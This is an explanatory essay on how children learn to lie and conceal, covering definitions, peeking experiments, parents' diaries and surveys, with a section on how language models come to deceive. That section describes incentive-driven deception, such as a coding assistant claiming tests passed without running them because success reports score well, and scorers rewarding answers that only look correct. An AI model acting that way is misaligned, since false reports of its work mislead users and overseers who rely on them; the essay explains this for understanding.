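# How children learn to lie and conceal, and how language models come to deceive

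## What a lie is and what it takes to tell one

Children begin to deny their misdeeds at about two or three, but they need several more years before they can keep up a denial under questioning. Much of the evidence comes from one experimental setup, in which a researcher plays a guessing game with a four-year-old, sets out a toy the child has not seen, tells the child not to peek, and leaves the room. The child peeks, but says "no" when the researcher comes back and asks "Did you peek?" The researcher then asks what the toy might be, and the child reveals the lie by naming it.

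Psychologists call this set-up the temptation resistance task. In *Origins of Lying*, Lewis (2015) describes a version he and his colleagues built for children too young to speak fluently. The toy is behind the child, the researcher stays away for up to five minutes, and a hidden camera records whether the child turns round. The recording lets the researcher check whether a "no" is false. Young children often make the slip at the end. *It takes one to know one* (Yeter, Kooi and colleagues, 2025) recounts a 2002 experiment by the psychologists Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee in which children under five often denied peeking and then named the toy.

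Language models, the programs that write a chatbot's answers, can also leave people with false beliefs. Comparing them with children requires careful wording because everyday English uses "lying" and "deceiving" almost interchangeably.

### Lie, deception, concealment

The child's "no" is false, but whether it is a lie depends on what the child believed and intended. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes false and makes so that the listener will believe it. This is close to the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), which separately requires that the speaker address the statement to another person.

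A statement does not have to be false to be a lie. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is somewhere else, but the guards find the comrade in the cemetery and arrest him. The prisoner lied, but he deceived nobody about the hiding place. A lie also does not have to be believed. A girl who knows she has homework but says she has none is lying even if nobody believes her. So the child's "no" in the peeking scene is still a lie after the child gives it away by naming the toy, provided the child wanted the researcher to believe it.

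Deception is any act, spoken or not, that creates or maintains a false belief in someone else and benefits the deceiver by doing so. An attempt that fails is not deception. A person can also deceive by saying something true. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week, and she answers that he has been ill for two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him the night before. Mary has not lied, but she has deceived John if he concludes that she hasn't seen her ex-boyfriend.

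Concealment means keeping a fact from another person by hiding, silence, omission or feigned ignorance, with or without a false statement. A child who says nothing about a broken cup may only keep a parent from finding out. If the parent still believes the cup is whole, and the child escapes a scolding as a result, the silence is also deception.

These distinctions change the numbers researchers report. In Lewis's first study, of children between two and a half and three, 38 percent of those who peeked denied it and another 24 percent did not answer. He adds the two and concludes that 62 percent deceived in some way. On the traditional definition, which requires a statement, only the 38 percent can have lied. Some psychologists count deliberate withholding as lying, but this loses a useful distinction between lying and other intentional deceiving.

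A false statement can also have no intention behind it, and small children seem to make many such statements. *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds* (Białecka-Pikul, Białek and colleagues, 2022) had enough non-peekers in its sample to examine their answers, and 40 percent of them said that they had peeked. They had no obvious reason to say so, and possibly did because toddlers tend to say "yes" to adults' questions whatever the facts. If toddlers can say "yes" regardless of the facts, they might say "no" in the same way. In 1909 Clara and William Stern, who studied children's speech, coined the term "pseudo-lies" for early false utterances that are mistakes or wishes. On this reading, "no" from a child who peeked may mean something like "I wish I hadn't".

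Leakage control is keeping later statements consistent with a lie, for example by not naming a toy one claims not to have seen. Yeter and colleagues wrote a story in which a son fails to do this. A mother finds a half-eaten apple in her bed and asks her sons who put "something" there. Peter says he did not put anything in her bed. Tom says he did not put an apple in her bed, which reveals that he knew what she had found. A prosocial lie is a lie told to spare or benefit someone else, such as praise for an unwanted sweater from a grandmother. It is still a lie because the grandmother is supposed to believe it. A servant's "Madam is not at home" is not a lie if the visitor understands it as a polite way of saying that the moment is inconvenient.

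### Two definitions of deception

Researchers disagree about whether deception has to be intended. Under the functional definition, an act is deceptive if it misleads another individual to the actor's benefit, whether or not the actor intends it to. The best-known version of this definition comes from work on monkeys and apes. *Tactical deception in primates* (Whiten and Byrne, 1988) defines tactical deception as an act that an animal normally uses honestly but occasionally uses in a different context, where a familiar companion is likely to misread it, to the actor's advantage. In the paper's example, a baboon being chased by another stops and scans the horizon, as baboons do when they have spotted a predator or a neighbouring group. Nothing is there, but the pursuer stops to look and never resumes the chase.

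Whiten and Byrne asked 115 primatologists for similar cases and sorted the 75 records they had by what each act achieved. Concealment is one of their five main classes. They said explicitly that this classification leaves the animals' psychology open, and they discussed what further evidence would settle it. One record describes a female hamadryas baboon who spent twenty minutes edging about two metres to a spot behind a rock, where she groomed a young male, which the group's leader often did not tolerate. The leader, from where he lay, could see her back and the top of her head but not her hands or the young male. A simple rule such as "move until I can't see him" would not have produced that posture, so Whiten and Byrne infer that she was tracking what he could see. They draw no such inference about a chimpanzee who dropped his hands over his erection when an older male came round the corner.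 A habit of covering up would explain that just as well.

Under the intentional definition, which Carson gives in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, deceiving someone means, roughly, intentionally causing them to have false beliefs. The Scientist's *Can monkeys mislead* describes monkeys whose alarm calls cleared rivals off feeding platforms. The monkeys called more when the bananas lay on only one or two platforms. This looks like functional deception, but it may not meet the intentional definition, because the researchers could not tell whether a caller understood that it was creating a false belief.

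Deception that an animal learns through reward falls between automatic and intentional deception. The behavioural scientist Robert Mitchell gave it its own level in a scale that *Catch me if you can*, a paper on wild mice, summarises. The lowest level is fixed mimicry, such as daisy petals with spots that look like female bee flies. The next is an automatic reaction to a stimulus, such as a mouse freezing at the smell of a predator. Above these are misleading acts that an animal has learned through reward and performs on purpose, but not in order to mislead. The animal intends to deceive only at the top level.

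The age of a child's "first deception" depends heavily on the definition. Vasudevi Reddy, a psychologist, applied Whiten and Byrne's functional classes to infants and toddlers and included teasing, pretending, distracting and concealing. *Just kidding* describes eight-month-old babies who hold out an object to a parent and pull it back as the parent reaches. They also smile, watch for a reaction and rarely repeat a trick that upsets anyone, so it is fair to call this play rather than deception. Parents report first lies from about two and a half. Under a strict reading of the intentional definition, the first deception might not come until about four, when children can usually show in a test that they understand false beliefs. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues mention a possible middle stage, in which a toddler acts to change what the adult does without any particular view about what the adult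 thinks. Even if the babies' teasing is left out, the choice of definition can change the age by about a year and a half, with no disagreement about what the children did.

### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to other people and to use these to predict what they will do. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) retells the story used in the standard test. Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The child taking the test has to say where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back.

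Four- and five-year-olds often answer that Maxi will look in the cupboard. Three-year-olds typically point to the drawer, where the chocolate really is. The story gives Maxi a false belief because, if his belief were true, a child could answer correctly by reporting where the chocolate is, without thinking about Maxi's mind. A child who guessed between the two hiding places would be right half the time. Young preschoolers do worse, which shows that their error is systematic.

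Wellman and colleagues pooled 178 studies to test critics' argument that three-year-olds fail the story because its wording or the load on their memory makes it needlessly hard. Some changes to the task improved children's performance, but across countries and versions of the task, children still moved from below chance to above it during the preschool years. The researchers take this as evidence of a real change in how children understand minds.

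Maxi's story tests first-order false belief, the understanding that another person can believe something untrue. Second-order false belief is the understanding that one person can be wrong about what another believes. Yeter and colleagues test it with a story about a brother and sister, Kevin and Marieke. Kevin leaves his chocolate in a drawer. Marieke moves it to the toy box, and Kevin watches through the window without her noticing. The child has to say where Marieke thinks Kevin will look. The right answer is the drawer, because Marieke does not know that Kevin saw her move the chocolate. Children start to get such questions right somewhere between the ages of five and nine.

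Lying seems to require both. To deny peeking in order to deceive, a child has to understand that the researcher was out of the room and can be led to believe something false. The question about the toy is harder, because the child has to work out what the researcher, having accepted the denial, will expect the child to know, and then give an answer that fits. Talwar, Gordon and Lee (2007), in *Lying in the Elementary School Years*, studied this idea in school-age children, using the answer to a trivia question in place of the toy.

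But a simple denial may need less than full false-belief understanding. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, point to earlier steps, such as understanding that other people want different things, or that someone else may not know something the child knows. A three-year-old who fails Maxi's story might still realise that the researcher did not see.

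### Executive function

Executive function is the set of mental control processes that people use when habit will not do. Psychologists usually divide it into three parts.

Inhibitory control is the ability to hold back a ready response. A liar should need it because the true answer comes to mind first and has to be held back. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues measured inhibitory control in toddlers by putting a crisp under a transparent cup and timing how long the child could wait. At two and a half, the children had to press a button for a dog or a cat but not for a frog.

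Working memory holds information in mind while a person uses it. A common test is to repeat a string of digits backwards. A liar has to remember what really happened while inventing something else, and then remember the invention. Simply saying "no" takes little working memory, but answering a series of follow-up questions takes much more.

A child uses cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between rules, to sort cards by colour and then, on request, by shape. A liar has to switch in the same way, answering harmless questions truthfully and the dangerous one falsely.

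Białecka-Pikul and colleagues describe a paradox in the peeking task. Only a child who peeks can lie about it, and peeking is itself a failure of inhibitory control. The task therefore selects children who did not hold back, and researchers then treat their denials as a sign that they can. This is one reason to treat the argument from executive function as a prediction, and the measured links are small.

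### How language models learn

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers that turns a stretch of text into probabilities for what comes next. Developers usually set those numbers in stages, and "feedback" means something different at each.

Pretraining is the first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text (a word or part of one) in a very large collection. The program shows the model a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. If it gave the piece that actually comes next a probability *p*, the penalty is −ln *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. The program then slightly adjusts the model's numbers to reduce the penalty, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The penalty depends on how well the model predicted the text, not on whether the text is true, so the model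 also gets better at continuing the novels, advertisements and transcripts of people lying in the collection.

Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on chosen examples of the wanted behaviour. People write or select requests and good answers to them, and the program usually applies the same penalty to the answers as in pretraining. The feedback now measures how far the model's output is from the chosen answer. This resembles learning from a demonstration, and the model can also pick up the demonstrations' flaws.

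In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The scorer may be a person, a second model trained to predict people's preferences, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. In the simplest case, the feedback is one number for a whole answer, which doesn't show what a better answer would have been. The scorer can also be wrong. If it cannot distinguish a correct answer from one that only looks correct, it gives both the same score, and training makes both more likely.

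### Deception in a language model

In instructed deception, a model deceives because someone told it to, as when a user asks it to bluff in a game. In incentive-driven deception, nobody has told the model to deceive, but the situation rewards it. For example, a coding assistant might report that tests passed when it never ran them, because reports of success score well. The distinction is not always clear, since an instruction such as "Win at any cost" encourages deception without mentioning it.

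From here on, "deception" in a language model has the functional sense unless an intention is stated. The output must give someone a false belief, and this must earn the model a higher score or move it closer to a goal it has in the task. A wrong date for a battle is normally just an error, because the model gains nothing by it. On Mitchell's scale, misleading answers that a model has learned through reward would fit most naturally with the tricks an animal has learned because they worked. The same may be true of a toddler who has found that saying "no" ends the questioning. Calling a model's statement a lie takes more evidence, because a liar must believe the statement is false, and it is much harder to establish what a model believes, if anything, than to check how its words affect a reader.

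## Diaries, home observation and parents' reports of the first deceptions

Parents who kept diaries supplied the earliest detailed evidence on when children begin to deceive. *A Biographical Sketch of an Infant* (1877) draws on notes Charles Darwin had taken decades earlier on his eldest son, William. When William was about two years and seven months old, Darwin met him coming out of the dining room with unnaturally bright eyes and an odd manner, and discovered that he had been taking powdered sugar, which he had been told not to do. Two weeks later William came out of the same room eyeing his pinafore, which he had rolled up. He said there was nothing in it and kept telling his father to go away. Darwin looked anyway, found it stained with pickle juice, and called the episode "carefully planned deceit".

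In his original entry, dated 26 August 1842 and included in the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Darwin's observations on his children*, Darwin wrote only of "natural acting & deceit". He added the planning thirty-five years later, in the article. A child who rolls up his stained pinafore is hiding something, but he need not have planned it. The notebook also has a false denial that Darwin left out of the article. At about two years and five months, William kissed a woman by mistake, thought better of it, and told her that he had not. When she objected, he kept denying it. She knew that he had kissed her, so it is hard to say what he hoped to make her believe.

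Clara and William Stern, the psychologists who coined the term "pseudo-lies", kept a much larger record in Breslau. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *The Stern Diaries* (2019), they filled almost 5,000 pages on their children Hilde, Günther and Eva before they stopped systematic observation in 1912. Clara wrote down whatever struck her during the day, including attempts at lying. In separate sessions, one parent talked with a child about pictures or play while the other seemed to be working in the same room but took down the child's words in shorthand. The Sterns regularly reviewed their notes and devised small tests for anything still unclear.

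*Looking back* (Lamiell, 2011) describes what the Sterns concluded about lying in their 1909 book. Their basic definition of a lie was close to the traditional one and excluded honest mistakes. They used "pseudo-lies" for statements that a child knows are false but does not mean anyone to believe. At two and a half, their daughter Hilde pinched her brother. When her mother later told her that she had hurt him, Hilde said "No, no", which the Sterns took to mean that she did not want to hear about it. At three, she stood on a hill with her parents and claimed to see every sight they pointed out, and also something they asked about that was not there. The Sterns thought she was saying that she would like to see it.

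The Sterns could not identify one definite lie by their own children, who were nine, seven and five when the book came out. They admitted that the children had knowingly said false things in order to deceive. But they thought a "genuinely complete lie" also required persistence or planning, and their children gave in quickly. Their example of a complete lie comes from another family's daughter, whom they call Z. At four and a half, she broke a glass, hid the pieces in the oven, waited for the kitchen staff, took the pieces out again and asked the staff which of them had broken it. She also claimed to have watched one of them do it.

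Without that extra requirement, the Sterns' children did lie, even if they took the lie back a moment later. It may also matter that the Sterns were judging their own children, and that the clear case came from someone else's. Tye (2000), reviewing *Recollection, Testimony, and Lying in Early Childhood*, the English edition of the book, finds it surprising that the Sterns never considered observer bias in what they chose to write down.

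A diary can show that a particular child did something by a certain age. It can also record earlier events that a visiting researcher would miss. Darwin, for instance, knew that nobody had ever punished William, so he ruled out fear as the reason for the boy's odd manner. But a diary of one child provides little evidence about when children usually first lie or how often they do it. Darwin himself expected infants to develop their abilities at considerably different ages.

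### Lies that parents and visitors recorded

Newton, Reddy and Bull (2000), in *Children's everyday deception and performance on false-belief tasks*, extended the diary method to 24 young children. Over six months, they interviewed the parents and trained them to watch for their children's lies and record them on a dictaphone. The number and variety of deceptions that mothers reported were unrelated to whether a child passed tests of false belief, although some comparisons had only six children in a group. A second study followed one child of two and a half in more detail, also for six months.

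The records include denials, false excuses and false blame, but also lies that would not get the child out of trouble or win a treat. *Getting back to the rough ground* (Reddy, 2007) calls some of these bravado. One girl hated a toy spider, and her father threatened to fetch it if she did not behave. She said she didn't care and had been playing with it all day. Her mother, who had been with her all day, knew she had not gone near it. Another child fell off a table after a warning, bit his lip, forced a laugh and said it hadn't hurt.

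Some children kept a lie going over several turns of conversation. While a father was looking out anxiously for the postman, his child told him that the postman had already come. When the father disagreed, the child claimed to have seen the postman go past, then said he had come while the father was upstairs. The parents were starting to believe this when the child added that the postman had "brought something for me". The child could invent supporting details but could not yet tell which ones would expose the lie.

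The two-and-a-half-year-old in the second study told an aunt that his father was upstairs, with no reason to think so. When the father's voice came from the back door, the boy said at once that his "other daddy" was upstairs. No adult would believe this, but it fits his earlier statement. Reddy distinguishes implausible lies from inappropriate ones. An implausible lie may show only that a child knows little about the world. An inappropriate lie could not serve its purpose even if the listener believed it, which would suggest that the child does not understand what the lie is for. She found only one rather doubtful excuse in the collection, from a child who claimed a sore throat to avoid going to bed. Blaming toys was also fairly rare. Nine of the 24 children did it at least once, and three did it more than once. Children usually blamed a brother or sister, and the one exception had no siblings.

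How researchers ask the question affects what parents report. Reddy notes that parents who answered from memory and in general terms reported little lying before the age of four. But parents whom Newton asked to watch their three-year-olds described some of the children's behaviour as deceptive. The parents answering from memory may have forgotten minor lies, or those who were watching may have become too ready to see lies.

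Visiting observers avoid some of these problems. For a 2003 study, the psychologists Wilson, Smith and Ross videotaped families at home, with two siblings and at least one parent present. Reddy reports that even in two-hour visits, they saw two-thirds of the two-and-a-half-year-olds lie. Four-year-olds used plain denials at least as much as the younger children did, though one might expect more elaborate lies to replace them with age. The only two implausible lies came from four-year-olds. The lies did not generally succeed, so other people's responses gave the children little reason to keep lying.

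Some advice for parents gives more exact rates. PBS's *Why Kids Lie and What to Do About It* puts the average at one lie every two hours for four-year-olds and one every hour for six-year-olds. These averages hide differences between children, and they can include only the lies that somebody recognised. Home records therefore overrepresent clumsy lies, and they probably miss more as children get better at lying.

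### Before children can talk

To classify infants' acts, Reddy went back to two earlier studies of play and teasing, in which nobody had asked the parents about deception. She had to adapt Whiten and Byrne's criteria. Parents are rarely fooled for long, so she accepted acts that misled them briefly or could have done so. The baby had to benefit, but attention or a funny reaction was enough. The baby also had to use the same gesture or expression honestly at other times. Reddy excluded tricks that had become an established game.

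The earliest cases of concealment and fake crying involve eight-month-old babies. One boy loved to pull the living-room curtain shut. He usually waited until his mother went to the kitchen, then went to the curtain while looking over his shoulder. A girl who woke in the night shouted for about thirty seconds without tears, stopped to listen for her mother, who was secretly watching, and started again. Parents also described babies who sat still and did not respond when someone called them away from something they were enjoying, although a stiff back and rigid neck showed that they had heard.

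By eleven months there were stranger cases. A girl who did not want her toast held her mother's gaze while she slipped it under her arm and threw it behind her. A boy reaching for a rubber plant turned the reach into a wave each time his mother said no. Another girl, who already named her parents correctly, pointed at her mother and insisted she was "Daddy" until her expression gave her away. Several times a week, a boy of thirteen months stared solemnly into his mother's eyes at the changing mat while he undid his nappy.

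Other kinds of deception came later. Reddy found no reports of infants hiding their interest in an object that a rival might want until at least the middle of the second year. She found only isolated reports from that year of children using their bodies to hide what they were doing. Her one example of a child directing someone's attention to a distant place, published in 1896, is of a boy of about a year and a half who apparently distracted his mother before throwing a glove out of his pram. These later tricks require the child to keep track of another person and a separate object or place, whereas the early ones mostly involve the baby and one other person at close range.

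One can accept these descriptions and still doubt that all the episodes are deception. Reddy acknowledges that Whiten and Byrne might have classed the curtain episode as mere avoidance, but she includes it partly because the boy kept checking whether anyone was looking. *Just kidding* treats much of the same material as playful teasing. In its account, babies try something forbidden or refuse to do what is expected, usually when little else is happening, and so explore what they can do and what other people will accept. This explanation fits the baby who says "Daddy" to her mother and waits for a reaction, but it fits the girl with the toast less well, because she seems to have wanted her mother not to notice.

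### The Early Deception Survey

A collection of striking episodes cannot show how common such episodes are, so psychologists have turned to questionnaires. Froese, Eaton and Glenwright (2011), in *Parent reported child deception*, used answers from 179 parents to build a nine-item scale of the kinds of lie preschoolers tell, and found that scores rose with age. Hoicka, Prouten and colleagues (2026), in *The early deception survey (EDS)*, report five studies of children under four, which start in infancy and cover deception without words as well as spoken lies.

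In the first, exploratory study, 130 parents described 16 types of deception, and the earliest report concerned a child of 8 months. Parents typically said that the child had deceived someone within the past day. In the second study, with 167 participants, and the third, with 382, the researchers found that the 16 items worked as a single scale with good internal reliability for children from 10 to 47 months. Parents who reported one type of deception tended to report others as well. This makes a total score reasonable, but it does not show that one ability underlies all 16 types, since older children do more of most things and some parents may be readier than others to answer "yes".

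The researchers also used a model to estimate from their sample when children first show at least one type of deception. The estimates are 10 months for 25 percent of children, 16 months for half, 24 months for 75 percent and 38 months for 97.5 percent. These are not estimates of when children first lie, since any one type is enough to count and a ten-month-old may only have pretended not to hear. In press coverage, the University of Bristol's *Research shows some babies can grasp art of deception* gives the halfway point as 17 months and describes it as the age at which children understand deception, while the paper's estimate is of when they first do it.

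The Bristol announcement is more useful on the order in which the types of deception appear. Two-year-olds typically deceive through actions or with very few words. They hide things, do something forbidden in secret, pretend not to hear when told to tidy up, or shake their heads when asked whether they ate the chocolate. Some make simple excuses, such as needing the toilet. At three they begin to exaggerate, such as by claiming to have eaten all their peas after eating a quarter of them, and to invent things, such as a ghost that ate the chocolate. They also pretend not to know or understand, and they leave things out. A child may truthfully report that his brother hit him without mentioning that he hit first. Three-year-olds also distract people by telling them to "look over there", although Reddy's eleven-month-old with the toast already used her eyes for a simpler kind of distraction.

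Parents who said they deceived their children more also reported that the children understood more about deception. Most parents did not report encouraging deception, but those who did said their children understood it better and deceived more. Children may learn deception from a parent's example, but the correlation does not establish this. The same parent reported on both their own behavior and the child's, and a parent who pays attention to deception may notice more of it in everyone.

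Some of the remaining results support the survey and others count against it. When Hoicka and colleagues followed 203 children over time, those who scored higher than the others tended to do so again later. Among 610 children, scores also correlated with scores on a broader questionnaire about social skills, from joint attention to the understanding of beliefs, developed in *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)* (Hoicka, Soy-Telli, Prouten and colleagues, 2022). But parents answer both questionnaires, and a parent who thinks a child unusually clever may give high answers on each. In the group of 203, moreover, scores on one questionnaire did not predict later scores on the other.

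Two parents of the same child agreed strongly in a sample of 28, but parents and early-years educators agreed poorly in a sample of 10. Two parents live with the child and probably tell each other about the same incidents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. An educator sees the child in a group and under different rules. The child may behave differently there, or the educator may take the same behaviour for play, but the sample is too small to tell. Younger and less educated parents reported higher scores overall, which could reflect either what their children did or what the parents were willing to call deception.

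Survey scores were unrelated to how 85 children did on deception tasks in the laboratory. If both methods measured one general ability to deceive, the children whose parents reported the most deception should have deceived more readily in the tasks. The survey may measure how parents see their children as much as it measures the children themselves. The tasks may also be too narrow, since each tests one kind of deception on one day with a stranger, while parents report on many kinds at home, where the child knows the rules and the people. A child who cannot deceive when a game calls for it might still do so to keep a biscuit. Heinrich and Liszkowski (2021) designed a more natural interaction for *Three-year-olds' spontaneous lying in a novel interaction-based paradigm* because earlier research had relied mostly on explicit tasks.

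With a sample of 85 children, researchers have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, but less than an even chance of detecting one of 0.2. They could therefore have missed a weak correlation here, but probably not a strong one. Until someone explains the mismatch, the survey is better evidence of what parents notice, and when, than of how well a particular child deceives.

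### Learned routine or real deception?

The psychologist Josef Perner argued in 1991 that children use their early "lies" too rigidly for them to be real deception. In his view, they are strategies that have previously got the child out of something unpleasant. A toddler says "no" because it has worked before, much as another might say "please" to get a biscuit, and needs no idea of what the parent believes. Perner's example is a child who says he can't go to bed because he is too tired. The child has learned that tiredness is an accepted excuse, and uses it even though being tired is a reason to go to bed.

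Newton and colleagues answered that their two-and-a-half-year-old's deceptions were too varied, and too well suited to the circumstances, to be "blind" strategies of this kind. Their best evidence is the bravado lies, because it is hard to see how a child could learn by rote to claim to have spent the day playing with a hated spider. Reddy adds that lies rarely worked in the home observations by Wilson, Smith and Ross, so children should not have learned much from reward.

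The point about reward is weaker than it seems, because an occasional success can keep a habit going and even a lie that fails may postpone a scolding. The bravado lies are better evidence against a fixed routine, but a child can vary what they say without intending to deceive. "It didn't hurt" might be simple defiance, and the Sterns would probably have called it a defence against unpleasantness. The boy who altered his story about his "other daddy" is harder to explain this way, because he changed what he said to protect an earlier statement. However, his mother laughed at the remark, and it is only one example from one child.

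Reddy also argues that babies' honest and deceptive acts should be interpreted by the same standard. Psychologists generally accept that a baby of about a year who points at something means to inform another person, so she reasons that a baby of the same age who deliberately misnames her mother is misinforming. This is a fair argument, but a sceptic can accept it and interpret both acts cautiously. Reddy thinks babies notice and enjoy another person's surprise or mistaken reaction, and that this draws them into more complicated tricks. She does not claim that they form ideas about other people's beliefs.

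On this account babies also learn to deceive from the consequences of their actions, so Reddy and Perner disagree less than the dispute suggests. Newton and colleagues even propose that children may learn to lie the same way they learn to speak. The disagreement is about what the child has learned. Perner thinks a toddler has learned that certain words tend to end trouble, while Reddy thinks the child has learned something about misleading people and should be able to use it in a new situation with new words. The home records support Reddy's view for some children aged two and a half, but they are much less clear for infants, whose tricks are simpler and whose parents supply most of the interpretation.

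More diaries of the same kind would not settle the question for infants. The boy with the curtain may have understood that his mother could not see him from the kitchen, or he may have learned that nobody says "no" when she is out of the room. At home, she stops seeing him when she leaves the room, so he would go for the curtain under either explanation. A researcher could separate the two by having her stay in the room with her eyes covered. If the boy went for the curtain then, he would seem to be keeping track of what she could see, though he might still not understand that she could believe something false.

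## Laboratory tests of children who hide a misdeed

Most experiments on children's lies about their own misdeeds use the temptation resistance task, because it lets researchers ask every child the same question and check with a hidden camera whether a denial is false. Parents at home often have to guess. How much researchers can conclude from a denial depends on the details of the procedure.

### From the forbidden toy to the follow-up question

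In Li's (2009) script, the guessing game starts with two easy practice rounds, in which a sound helps the child guess the toy. Before the last round, a second adult interrupts with a request, giving the experimenter a reason to leave the room for a minute.

The sound in this last round must not reveal which toy is hidden. In *Emergence of Lying in Very Young Children*, Evans and Lee (2013) used matching sounds for practice, such as quacking for a duck, and then played a musical card unrelated to the hidden toy. A child who names that toy correctly has probably seen it.

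The experimenter then asks whether the child peeked. Researchers call children who peeked and admit it confessors, and those who peeked and deny it lie-tellers. Next she asks, "What do you think it is?" This question tests leakage control. A child who has denied peeking can pass by saying "I don't know" or by guessing some other toy. Many fail, and some explain how they knew. Trum, writing in McGill University's newspaper, quotes a child who denied looking, guessed "a red doggie", and explained, "Because I saw it!"

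A child who did not peek and says "no" is telling the truth, so researchers calculate the lying rate among peekers only. This tends to leave out the toddlers with better inhibitory control. Older children resist peeking more often, so the six-year-olds who peek are less typical of their age than the two-year-olds who peek. Some of the change in lying with age could come from this difference in who peeks.

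### Two- and three-year-olds

In *Deception in 3-Year-Olds* (1989), Lewis, Stanger and Sullivan tested 33 children between two and a half and three. Only four went the full five minutes without peeking, and 38 percent of those who peeked denied it. The children's faces and movements did not distinguish the deceivers from the truth-tellers. Lewis suggests that the children had already learned to lie fairly well. But a child who says "no" without thinking about what the experimenter will believe isn't trying to hide anything, and might look just as relaxed as a skilled liar.

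Evans and Lee tested 65 children between 25 and 48 months. Some were too young to leave alone, so the experimenter stayed in the room and rummaged in a bin for a minute with her back turned. Fifty-two of the children (80 percent) peeked at the toy, and 40 percent of these denied it. Most of those who lied then gave themselves away when asked about the toy.

Nine of the ten peekers aged 43 to 48 months lied, compared with between a quarter and a third of the peekers in the younger groups. Jarrett (2013), in *Lying is common at age two, becomes the norm by three*, called the majority of three-year-olds practised liars, although most of the peekers under 43 months confessed. The oldest group's result is also imprecise, because nine liars out of only ten peekers is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 55 percent to nearly 100 percent.

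Williams (2015), in *The Development of Lie-telling*, found a similar rate in another 65 children, aged two and a half to three and a half. Fifty-eight of them peeked, and 29 percent of those who peeked lied.

Białecka-Pikul and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 252 Polish two-and-a-half-year-olds of almost exactly the same age. The researchers hid the toy in a box with slots, and a child could peek by lifting the box or looking through a slot. In most cases a parent stayed in the room. Only 35 percent of the children peeked. The researchers suggest that Polish toddlers may follow adults' rules more readily than North American ones, and that bending down to a slot may be harder than looking over one's shoulder. Having a parent in the room made no measurable difference.

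They report that 27 percent of the peekers lied, but only 12 of these 24 children said "no". The other 12 did not answer the first question and then said they did not know what was in the box, or named something else. Another 28 peekers were never asked the question, because they had left the toy in plain view.

The same children had taken tests of inhibitory control at three different ages. At two, those who later peeked had waited an average of 47 seconds for a crisp, while those who later resisted the toy had waited 73. But peekers who lied had waited about as long as peekers who confessed (44 and 48 seconds). This suggests that the ability to wait has more effect on whether a toddler peeks than on what the toddler says afterwards. Only about 20 children in each of the lying and confessing groups had taken the test, so the researchers could have missed a modest difference. Studies by Evans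 and Lee and by Williams, which used other tests, found better self-control among the liars.

The Polish results also show why the leakage question may not work at this age. Ten of the 12 children who denied peeking did not name the toy, a bear. In an older child, this would count as keeping up the lie. But 17 of the 25 who had just admitted peeking did not name it either, though they had nothing left to hide. They may have forgotten the bear, not known what to call it, or not seen it properly.

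### From preschool to adolescence

*Deception by Young Children Following Noncompliance* (Polak and Harris, 1999) tested whether preschoolers who deny a misdeed have simply forgotten it. Some children were told not to touch a toy guitar while the experimenter was away, and others were encouraged to touch it. Every child in the encouraged group who touched the guitar later said so, but many of the children who had disobeyed denied it. Children of this age can evidently remember a few minutes later that they touched the guitar, so forgetting probably doesn't explain the denials.

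In *Development of Lying to Conceal a Transgression*, Talwar and Lee (2002) tested children aged three to seven. Most of the children peeked. About half of the three-year-olds who peeked confessed, while most of the older ones lied. The researchers then showed film of the children to adults who did not know which had peeked. The adults could not pick out the liars from their expressions, but they could identify most of them from what they went on to say.

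In an experiment described by PsyPost, 74 percent of the children who lied gave themselves away when answering a follow-up question. The share was about 80 percent among three- and four-year-olds, 70 percent among five-year-olds, and 50 percent among six- and seven-year-olds.

Talwar and Lee (2008), in *Social and Cognitive Correlates of Children's Lying Behavior*, extended the age range to eight. The Artful Parent's *Children who start lying around three or four* summarises what appears to be the same experiment, in which 82 percent of 150 children peeked and 64 percent of the peekers lied after promising to tell the truth. Children who denied peeking tended to do better on tests of first-order false belief and inhibitory control, and those who kept up the lie did better on tests of second-order false belief.

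Other results show higher rates of lying. In a later study of more than 180 children aged three to six, Lewis found that 35 percent of the six-year-olds did not peek at the toy, and that all the six-year-olds who did peek denied it. Summaries of the research also differ. The New Republic's *Lying to Your Kids—Even for Good Reasons—Will Turn Them Into Liars* reports that 90 percent of four-year-olds lie in this situation, while Białecka-Pikul and colleagues put the figure at 50 to 60 percent of the peekers. There is no single correct rate for each age, because the procedures differ in how tempting the toy is, how long the child waits and what the experimenter says before asking.

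School-age children need a different temptation, so Talwar, Gordon and Lee (2007) used a trivia question. They asked 172 children aged six to eleven not to look at the answer while they were alone. Half looked, and most of those lied about it. Follow-up questions could then lead them to reveal something that only a child who had looked would know. Older children were better at avoiding this, but even at these ages some contradicted their denials.

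Evans and Lee (2011), in *Verbal Deception From Late Childhood to Middle Adolescence*, left 8- to 16-year-olds alone with the answers to a test. Most peeked. Those with better executive function told more sophisticated lies but were no more likely to lie. Among the toddlers, by contrast, Evans and Lee found that executive function predicted who lied at all. Almost any ten-year-old can say "no", so lying at that age probably depends more on whether the child wants to. The New Republic reports that the proportion of liars rises until about 15, then falls to about 70 percent at 17.

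Because peeking rates vary so much, the lying rate among peekers can differ greatly from the share of all children who lied. The last column below shows that share, calculated by multiplying the peeking rate by the lying rate among peekers.

| Study | Age | Children | Peeked | Peekers who lied | All children who lied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis, Stanger and Sullivan | 2½ to 3 | 33 | 88% | 38% | 33% |
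| Evans and Lee | 2 to 3 | 65 | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| Williams | 2½ to 3½ | 65 | 89% | 29% | 26% |
| Białecka-Pikul and colleagues | 2½ | 252 | 35% | 27% | 10% |
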